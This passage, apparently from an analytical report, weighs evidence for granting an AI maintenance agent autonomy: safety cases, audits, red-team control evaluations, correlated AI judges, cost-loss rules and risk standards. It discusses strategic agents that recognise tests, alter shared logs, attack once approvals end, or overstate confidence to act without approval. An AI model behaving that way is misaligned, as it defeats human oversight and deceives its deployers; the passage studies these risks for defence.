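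They also find mistakes in how some AI safety cases are built. One published framework offers evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to that claim. A list of test results can look like a safety case but leave the reader to guess why the results matter. Their own example covers two hazards: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the argument includes measures taken during development, at release and afterwards.

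The criticism applies less to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 than to the frameworks the paper mainly discusses. Anthropic's first general claim concerns how it trained the model, and the report states which future events would undermine the argument. However, nobody designs a neural network's behaviour part by part, as engineers design an engine, so a record of careful training decisions is weaker evidence of how the finished product will behave. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that many quantitative engineering methods will be hard to apply to advanced AI.

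The company has more control over the agent's permissions than over its training. If it begins the safety case before setting up the agent, it can notice that the agent does not need access to the backup server and never grant that access. Otherwise, it may spend months arguing that the agent will not misuse it.

### Independent challenge

Most proposed remedies for bias assign someone to find fault with the safety case. Hawkins proposes that developers stop after each level of the argument, look for rebutting and undercutting challenges, and address them before continuing. Independent reviewers would then examine the whole case, possibly several times.

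Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend that outside experts write a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous. Regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case and make sure that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This objection concerns the form of the document and gives no reason to think that a strong opposing case would fail to expose weaknesses.

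METR's work is some evidence that outside challenge makes a difference. After METR commented on the first draft of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic revised it, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones as a result. METR's questions also revealed that one employee in the survey had never directly answered. According to rud.is, METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

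### The position of a company that buys its agent

A company that did not develop its agent depends on what the developer and its reviewers choose to tell it. It should first check whether the developer's claims cover its own use. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 covers sabotage that could lead to catastrophe, mostly through the model's use inside Anthropic, so the loss of one customer's database is far outside its scope.

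The same fact can even support the developer's case and weaken the buyer's. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes deleted files by accident, and treats such errors as a sign that the model is too unreliable to hide a secret goal across many tests. A company about to let the model change its systems without approval would see the deleted files as a reason to worry.

A buyer's safeguards may also differ from the developer's. Anthropic's argument depends partly on its internal monitoring, but for outside customers it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems. METR thought the report should also have listed as a condition for its conclusion that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. A buyer has a similar reason to ask which safeguards the developer's argument assumes and whether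 the buyer's own are as good. Hawkins suggests that designers state explicitly which claims depend on how people operate a system, so that operators know what they have to keep true.

Redactions make these questions harder to answer. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have added little to the public's understanding of the risk. A buyer can't check that judgment, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to play down a passage that matters. METR also dropped some objections because of information it received privately, so readers can't always see why it changed its mind.

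The reviewer's independence is also limited, because Anthropic could redact or veto both of these reviews and METR's later one. Anthropic did not use the veto, even though one review said that its evidence was inadequate, which is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism. METR says that it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Not every report receives the same scrutiny. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

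A buyer also needs to check which version of a report a reviewer assessed. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the draft METR had seen, though perhaps not word for word. A review can also arrive too late to help with the newest model. METR finished its updated review of the automated research section at the end of April, and warned that neither the section nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview.

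In its own safety case, the company should therefore treat the developer's report as evidence for a subclaim about the underlying model. The company could require the developer, by contract, to tell it about model changes, serious incidents and any event the developer has listed as a reason to reconsider its argument. For the $50 million disaster, the company should rely as far as possible on things it can test itself, such as whether the agent's credentials open the backup server. That part of the case would then hold even if the developer's report were wrong.

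## How far different kinds of evidence support one another

The company's records, audit results, red team report and safety case all support ending the approvals for routine updates. However, they may be evidence for different claims or share a single mistake, so they may not provide four separate reasons for confidence. The table compares them, using results from earlier sections.

| Support | Question it answers | Failures it can reveal | Main assumption | What defeats it | Strongest claim it supports |
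|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | How often has the agent failed in real use? | Fairly common failures that somebody notices | Future work and conditions resemble past ones | A new model, new work, unnoticed failures or a strategic agent | A ceiling on the failure rate for this version, this work and this level of oversight |
| Sampling audit | How much of the agent's work is bad, including failures nobody noticed? | Recurring and hidden faults | The sample is random and the checkers' sensitivity is known | Rare failures, or faults the checkers cannot recognise | A ceiling on the share of bad work, for faults the checkers can recognise |
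| Control evaluation | Would the safeguards stop an agent that was trying to cause harm? | Gaps in the safeguards | The testers are as able as the agent, and the test matches real use | An attack nobody tried, new permissions or a more capable model | A ceiling on the chance that a tested kind of attack succeeds, whatever the agent's aims |
| Safety case | Does all the evidence together justify this use? | Missing evidence, weak inferences and overlooked hazards | The evidence is sound and the list of hazards is complete | A defeater nobody looked for | The agent is safe enough for one stated use while stated conditions hold |

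A safety case organises existing evidence and is not an independent measurement. The company's safety case for routine updates draws only on the results from 40,000 updates, some planted faults and 100 failed attacks. A manager who counts those results and then counts the safety case as further support is counting the same evidence twice.

The company also cannot expect the safety case to produce a single probability that the agent is safe. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) notes that safety cases in industry usually combine statistics for some components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

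The other three kinds of support often concern different claims. The record puts an upper limit on the estimated rate of faulty updates, while the red team's result does so for the chance that an attack on the database succeeds. If both are good, the company has evidence about two risks, but neither result makes the other more believable. An audit supports the record more directly, because planting faults shows what share of them is caught, and the company needs that share to correct its failure count. When two pieces of evidence concern the same claim, their combined strength depends on whether they could both be wrong for the same reason.

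### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose the company uses two tests to find out whether its agent is strategic, and a strategic agent has a 5% chance of passing each. If the tests' errors are independent, such an agent passes both 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that 2% of the time a shared cause misleads both tests, and that their errors are otherwise independent. In the remaining 98% of cases, each test must be wrong about 3.06% of the time to keep its overall error rate at 5%. Both tests are then wrong with probability

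0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent tests. If the company began with a 5% suspicion, and sound agents always pass, two passes would reduce it to about 0.013% with independent tests but only to 0.11% with the shared cause. Adding more tests with the same weakness could never bring the joint error rate below 2%.

Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems and tentatively concluded that the techniques have many failure conditions in common.

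For the maintenance agent, the most worrying shared cause is its ability to recognise both tests. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records from conventional tests, it identified nearly all of them as tests, so a strategic agent with that ability could pass a second conventional test almost as reliably as the first. A more ordinary shared cause is a log that the agent can alter. If the record and the audit both rely on it, one deletion could corrupt both. Similarly, if the same engineers design the planted faults and brief the red team, a hazard they haven't thought of will be missing from both.

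### Arguments with two legs

Engineers in safety-critical industries often support one claim with two separate arguments. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to work out how much this helps, because the practice had no formal theory behind it. In one of their examples, a safety system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests represent real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the tests do, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the original 1%, but not the doubt about whether the tests represent real use.

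A second leg can help with that added doubt. Suppose each leg leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence. If *r* is the probability that both assumptions are false, the doubt with two legs is at most

0.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*

If the assumptions were independent, *r* would be 1% and confidence would rise to 89.1%. Confidence rises only to 85.5% when *r* is 5%, and it stays at 81% when the assumptions are always false together. The formula is conservative because it does not raise confidence further when both legs are sound.

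Combining different kinds of argument can give more confidence than any one of them alone. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine an argument from testing, which gives 81% confidence by itself, with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent, but 94.5% if there is a 5% chance that both assumptions are false.

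Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are usually independent. Engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use understood the system less well than they thought, so they should also trust their specification less. The problem occurs even in physics, where a study cited by Bloomfield and Littlewood found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants such as the speed of light, although scientists around the world were checking one another's work.

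*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a more detailed model of testing combined with proof. The testing leg relies on an *oracle*, a person or program that judges whether each result is correct, and the proof leg relies on the specification. In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 1.4%. In another example, a wrong specification raises the chance of a wrong oracle from 12.5% to 50%. Testing alone then leaves a 7.4% doubt, and adding a successful proof lowers it only to 6.2%.

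A good result from a second leg can even reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence is 99.96% after 10,006 tests without a failure, but falls to 96.7% when the proof also succeeds. They assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, whereas an attempted proof against a correct one would very probably have exposed some small fault in this system. Success therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. They concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would ever face the problem. Still, a company should be suspicious if its red team finds no weakness in safeguards it built in a hurry.

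### When AI models check one another

Many companies would like an AI model to do some of the checking, and the cheapest choice may be the model that did the work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked six models questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general. These were fairly small models working with images, so the figures may not apply to changes in computer systems.

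The evidence on code is more mixed. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems, with each model reviewing and rewriting drafts without running them. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems, and reviewing its own drafts left that figure unchanged. GPT-5.5 improved from 71.6% to 84.5% by reviewing its own drafts, and to 89.7% when Claude reviewed them. But Claude's success rate fell to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its drafts, so using a different reviewer doesn't help if that reviewer is too weak. The experiment measured final success, not whether the two models miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that none of the studies it reviewed directly measured the failures that an AI writer and an AI reviewer share.

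Buying the checker from another developer does not make it independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

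*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

which makes these three worth about 1.4. If two checkers with that correlation each missed 8% of the maintenance agent's bad changes, both would miss about 4.8% of them, instead of 0.64%.

Larger panels of models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and together they provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human readers also disagreed about some of the sentence pairs, so models might share fewer errors on a clearer task.

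The benefit of changing developers is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among the strongest models. They gained more independence by adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

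Correlated checkers can still be useful. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models was a better guide to the right answer than a single model's verdict on its own answers. But the checkers' error rates shouldn't be multiplied, because that assumes their errors are independent. For the most serious failures, the company should look for a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Restoring a backup every week, for example, directly tests whether the backup works, without relying on a model's reading of the logs.

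### When doubt outweighs the failure rate

Even a well-supported argument may be wrong. This became a practical problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that if people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true.

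Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − *x* that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *p* if the assessor is right, and the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The expected failure rate is then

*x* + (1 − *x*)*p*

To treat a rate of one in 1,000 as true on this basis, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000. When the claimed rate is very small, the worst-case expected rate depends almost entirely on the assessor's doubt about the claim. If the company is 99% confident that its maintenance agent causes a disaster at most once in 10 million changes, the worst-case expected rate is still just over 1%, or about ten disasters a week.

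One objection to basing a decision on such a figure is that it allows for an agent that destroys the database with every change, which would have been removed within a day. Bishop and colleagues also consider the result too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, but they show that it improves quickly with experience. An assessor who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05% starts with a worst case of about 1.05%. This falls to 0.30% after one success and 0.057% after 50, though it can never fall below 0.05%.

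This answers the objection for ordinary bad changes. If the company is 99% confident that at most one change in 10,000 is bad, a single clean week lowers the worst-case rate for the next change from about 1 in 99 to about 1 in 9,600. For disasters, doubt about the limit still makes a large difference after a full year without one. With 99% prior confidence in the limit of one in 10 million, the worst-case rate for the next change would be about 1.7 in 10 million, an expected cost of $8.60. With 90% confidence, it would be about 8.6 in 10 million, or $43.

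These improvements require that somebody notices every failure and that past operation represents future use. A strategic agent breaks the second condition because it might attack as soon as the approvals end, so the original worst case is much less far-fetched for such an agent. A 1% chance that the agent is strategic would mean an expected loss of up to $500,000, however low a failure rate the record supports.

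If the red team is right that an attack has at most a 3% chance of success, the expected loss falls to at most $15,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the red team overlooked an attack that always works. The worst-case chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 12.7%, and the expected loss is $63,500. About four fifths of this comes from the possibility of an overlooked attack, so a second red team with different methods would probably help the company more than another hundred attempts by the first.

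## How much evidence is enough for more autonomy

Ending every approval would save the company $260,000 a year, which is more than the expected loss of $63,500, so accepting that loss would be worthwhile if this were the only risk. Making the same comparison for a single change shows how reliable an agent must be before its deployer stops reviewing it.

### The cost of a review and the loss it prevents

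Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one change, *L* the loss from a failure, and *p* the probability that the change fails. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. A perfect reviewer removes that loss at a cost of *c*, so ending review is worthwhile when

*p* < *c*/*L*

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove an equivalent rule, that an agent that can ask a person for help should act by itself only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. For the maintenance agent's $5 reviews, the limit on the chance of error is 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000, for ordinary bad changes and 5/50,000,000, or 1 in 10 million, for disasters.

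Each limit alone allows the full $5 per change, so an agent that only just met both would cost the company an average of $10 per change. If ordinary bad changes happen once in 12,500 changes, they use up $4 of the $5. That leaves $1 for disasters, which may then happen at most once in 50 million changes.

Real reviewers miss some failures. If they catch a fraction *d* of them, a review prevents an expected loss of *dpL*, and the limit becomes *c*/(*dL*). For engineers who catch 75% of bad changes, the limit rises to 1 in 7,500. Worse reviewers make it easier to justify ending the reviews, because each review prevents less loss even though the agent is no safer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under that rule, if reviewers leave enough errors behind, review isn't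 worth its cost however unreliable the software is.

This has a convenient consequence for clean records. A record of *n* changes without a noticed failure puts a ceiling of 3/(*nd*) on the failure rate. Comparing this with *c*/(*dL*), the sensitivity cancels out, and the company needs

*n* > 3*L*/*c*

or 30,000 clean changes, whether its engineers are attentive or not. If 30,000 reviews have caught nothing, the reviews are probably not preventing $5 worth of harm each. The agent's 40,000 routine updates pass this test. Its other 12,000 changes clearly do not, because the engineers stopped 29 bad ones there, saving $1.45 million at a cost of $60,000.

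Passing the test doesn't show that the agent is good. If the engineers catch only a tenth of bad changes, a clean record over 30,000 changes is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Failures at that rate would cost about $50 per change with or without the approvals, so the company should improve its reviews rather than end them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, an agent already has more autonomy than the written policy allows. It suggests looking at how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

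A company can also keep a lighter form of review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model as a reviewer of drafts written by AI. Each look-up took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check of nine look-ups would save time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. One look-up caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them, though these figures are rough because each comes from 25 drafts. At that catch rate, a single look-up would save time if more than about 1.6% of drafts contained an error. Similarly, if a 30-second glance at a software update cost 50 cents and caught a third of bad updates, it would be worth keeping until the failure rate fell below about 1 in 33,000.

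A review can cost more than the reviewer's wages because it also delays other tasks waiting for the same person (*Queue & AI*, 2026). The code reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the first half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the second, probably because work was piling up. If such delays cost the company another $5 for each of the agent's updates, a perfect reviewer's limit for ordinary bad changes would double to 1 in 5,000. The cost of automated review is mostly computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when there is time for only some reviews, people should take the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review then saves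 no more than the one before.

The simple rule also assumes that one bad change doesn't lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models an agent whose actions build on earlier unreviewed ones, so the expected harm from each action grows with the share of actions the agent takes without review. If an isolated unreviewed action causes expected harm of about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the simple rule would end review, but the best policy in this model is still to review about a fifth of actions. If the harm is 80% of the review cost, the best policy is to review 92%. These examples assume a particular speed at which errors spread, which a company would have to estimate for its own case.

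### Irreversible harm and other people's losses

Multiplying probability by loss treats one $50 million disaster as no worse than 1,000 ordinary bad changes. A company worth $60 million has good reason to consider the disaster worse, because it would destroy five sixths of the company's value at once. Economists often allow for this by assuming that each halving of wealth is equally bad. On that assumption, the company should treat the disaster as a loss of about $108 million, which tightens the limit from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 21.5 million.

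Making the harm reversible may be cheaper than collecting more evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit how far a deployer automates an action: its severity, its reversibility, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists, and its exposure to attackers. It ranks reversibility as the most important, because an error that someone can undo costs only the repair. If the company kept every deleted database for 30 days and could restore one for $50,000, the limit for deletions would loosen from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, and a record of less than a year could show that the agent meets it. This works only if the agent cannot empty the recovery store and someone notices the deletion within 30 days.

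*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that a person must approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email, however confident the agent is. Applied literally, the rule would fill the engineers' queue with trivial requests, so it makes more sense for actions that are both irreversible and severe.

So far *L* has been the company's own loss. Suppose losing the database would also cost its customers $150 million, which nobody would repay. The total loss is then $200 million and the limit is 1 in 40 million, so a company that ignored its customers' losses would tolerate a disaster rate four times too high. The prospect of bankruptcy can loosen the limit further. A company worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so if it considered only its own losses, it would set the limit at 1 in 4 million. Liability rules and compulsory insurance can shift some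 of the customers' losses back to the deployer. Even then, the customers carry a risk while the company keeps the savings, so they might reasonably ask for a stricter limit than the one that minimises the total cost.

### Whether the stakes change what a deployer knows

The cost rule takes the probability of failure as given and uses the stakes only to decide what to do about it. Some philosophers think the stakes matter earlier, when someone decides what to accept or claims to know something.

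Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is also a choice about how strong the evidence needs to be. At 99.9%, the bound becomes about 6.9/*n*, and showing that at most one change in 10,000 is bad would take 69 clean weeks instead of 30.

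Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus could be good enough if the batch is meant for pet monkeys but not if it is meant for children, and the hypothesis itself does not determine which standard applies.

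Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report the probability of a hypothesis is to accept another hypothesis, that the probability has that value. This is doubtful as an argument about belief, since people can be 90% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. It better describes writing an audit report, because the auditor must decide which events count as failures and which assumptions are safe enough to make before reporting a failure rate.

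In a later debate about knowledge, the philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, and separately Jason Stanley, argued that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for them, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. In Fantl and McGrath's example, a stranger tells a passenger that a train stops at Foxboro. If the passenger hardly cares, this seems enough for them to know it. If their career depends on reaching Foxboro, they ought to ask someone else, which suggests that they do not yet know. On this view, people can reasonably act on what they know, so an engineer who ought to check an update again does not know that it is safe.

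Purists hold that knowledge depends only on matters connected with truth, such as the evidence and the reliability of the method. They can object that the rival view, on which stakes also affect knowledge, has an odd consequence. Suppose two engineers read the same test report on an update, but one looks after a spare server and the other the customer database. On the rival view, perhaps only the first knows that the update is safe, and the second might come to know it by insuring the database. For purists, the second engineer may know that the update is safe and still be right to check, because a mistake would be so expensive. Their opponents find it just as odd to say "I know it's safe, but I had better check".

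The dispute affects how the company should read other people's conclusions, but not when it should end its approvals, since both sides can accept the cost rule. A developer that calls its model "verified" may have chosen a standard of evidence suited to its own uses. If the stakes affect acceptance or knowledge, that verdict may not hold for a company with $50 million at risk. Otherwise, it may hold but still not be enough reason to act. Either way, the company should ask for the failure rate, the confidence level and the assumptions, and judge them against its own stakes. It should also reconsider its decision whenever it gives the agent more valuable systems to look after, even if the evidence is the same.

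### Standards that industries and developers use

Several established standards put numbers on acceptable risk, but they limit different things.

| Standard | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner | One in a billion flight hours |
| IEC 61508, lowest level | Dangerous failure of a safety system in continuous use | One in 100,000 hours |
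| IEC 61508, highest level | The same | One in 100 million hours |
| British tolerability limits | One person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| "No worse than a human" | The failure rate compared with people doing the same work | For American drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Severe harm from one incident, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | No fixed frequency |

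Aviation regulators based their limit for catastrophic failures on the accident record. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such faults together. They assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, which gives a limit of one per billion hours for each. Less severe failures have looser limits. The company could divide its total limit in the same way. If there are ten ways for the agent to destroy the database and its backups, each can have at most a tenth of the total, or 1 in 100 million changes.

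IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how dangerous the plant would be without the system, then choose one of four *safety integrity levels* according to how much the system must reduce the risk. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods for each level, largely because nobody can directly measure failure rates as low as the levels require. Following the methods therefore doesn't prove that a program meets the required rate.

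Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats risks above its upper limits as intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a yearly risk of death below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the cost rule, which allows stopping once the cost exceeds the benefit. If the company took "grossly disproportionate" to mean ten times the benefit, it would keep reviewing until the rate of ordinary bad changes fell to 1 in 100,000. The upper limits also protect people who bear a risk without sharing in the savings.

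The "no worse than a human" test can be too lenient for an agent, though it is appealing when a machine replaces a person because the public already tolerates the human failure rate. If the company's engineers ruin one change in 5,000, an agent with the same rate passes this test but fails the cost rule. An agent that does ten times as much work as the engineers at the same failure rate also causes ten times as many failures. And copies of an agent can share a fault, so 600 companies could lose their databases on the same day, whereas 600 engineers would normally make their mistakes at different times.

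The evidence needed also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because people approved their output, and proposes stricter requirements for agents that act alone.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Health and Safety Executive considers an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI estimates probability as well as severity, but it has no comparable maximum. It sorts models into tiers mainly by what they can do, and uses "holistic judgment" to decide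 whether a model has reached a tier. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached one, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

Tiers of this kind measure how much harm is possible, not how often it would happen. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts such thresholds with established standards, which normally start from a tolerable level of risk, and argues that capability thresholds often leave out circumstances outside the model, such as who might attack whom. These thresholds give a deployer little guidance, since losing the customer database would cost $50 million, a twentieth of OpenAI's $1 billion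 figure.

### Whether anyone could verify a numerical limit

Current rules for the most capable AI models leave much to interpretation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently" minimise risks before releasing a highly capable model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop report, finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with making biological weapons, lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

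A numerical threshold would make the rule clearer but not necessarily checkable. By the rule of three, a single nuclear site would need about 15,000 years without a major accident to show that the risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year. Nuclear engineers instead estimate such risks by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and barriers, many of which they can measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores a similar approach for AI, which divides a vague threshold into measurable elements and combines them in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on others.

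For the maintenance agent, the red team's result limits the expected cost of an attack on the database to $1.5 million, about six times what the company would save each year by ending the approvals. If the company would shut the agent down after one failed attack, ending the approvals would save more than hostile attacks are expected to cost when the chance of an attack within the year is below about 17%. No test can verify that chance, but a judgement that it is below 17% is much easier to defend than a claim that disasters happen less than once in 10 million changes.

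A frontier developer would have a harder time. To meet the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year with safeguards that let through 3% of attempts, it would have to argue that the chance of an attempt is below about 1 in 150 a year. The result would also depend on how uncertain the argument itself is. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Regulators could already check some of the parts, such as a monitor's sensitivity or the success rate of tested attacks, but calling the overall figure verified would be misleading while the chance of an attempt is a matter of judgement.

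### Asking for more confidence when more could go wrong

Several proposals from 2026 make the required confidence depend on the action. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope only if it fits the request, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and has the right authority. The probability that it meets all four conditions must be at least *α*(*R*), a threshold that never falls as the action's severity, *R*, rises. An agent might be free to disconnect a compromised computer, for example, but not to delete its data.

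Armesto and Kolb have not tested the idea, and they leave the values of *α* open. If the cost rule set *α* at 1 − *c*/*L*, the maintenance agent would need 99.99% confidence for a change that could cause an outage and 99.99999% for one that could destroy the database. They also point out that safe steps can be unsafe together. An institution may let the same person draft payments and approve them, but not approve a payment they drafted. Similarly, the maintenance agent might be allowed to delete old backups and to migrate a database, but not to delete the backups just before the migration.

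*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, but treats this as a design choice and does not derive the numbers. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) discusses agents that run networks and computer systems, much like the maintenance agent. An agent that only gives advice mostly wastes people's time when it fails, while one that carries out changes can break a system and then fail to restore it. The paper therefore calls for tighter limits on tools, stronger evidence and better ways of undoing changes as autonomy grows, a rule it describes as qualitative.

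If the company sets a separate limit for each kind of failure, a good average should not make up for exceeding one of them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes such limits and warns that several separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all of them hold. With five limits, the joint confidence could be as low as 75%. Using a 99% bound for each guarantees at least 95% overall. However, it also raises the number of failure-free changes needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 46,000.

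### Why an agent's own confidence makes a poor gate

Thresholds like these need a probability for each action, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent. A program could then allow every change that the agent reports as safe enough.

Many models judge their own accuracy badly even without an incentive to exaggerate it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Two of the models acted more often than they asked for help once their accuracy was above about 55%, while others still usually asked when it was over 90%. After training on worked examples, one small model applied the rule for weighing mistakes against requests for help almost perfectly, but only when the researchers told it how accurate its predictions were. Otherwise it invented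 estimates and made the right choice about 84% of the time. Newer models may do better. But in these training examples a mistake was at most 50 times as bad as asking for help, and for the maintenance agent it is at least 10,000 times as bad.

Rewarding accurate reports may not solve the problem. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that knows its true chance of success, *p*, and reports a confidence *r*. It loses (*r* − *p*)² for an inaccurate report, so by itself this penalty makes honesty the best policy. But the agent also gains a reward *v* whenever its report reaches a threshold *t* and it may act without approval. If *p* is below *t*, overstating its confidence pays when

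*v* > (*t* − *p*)²

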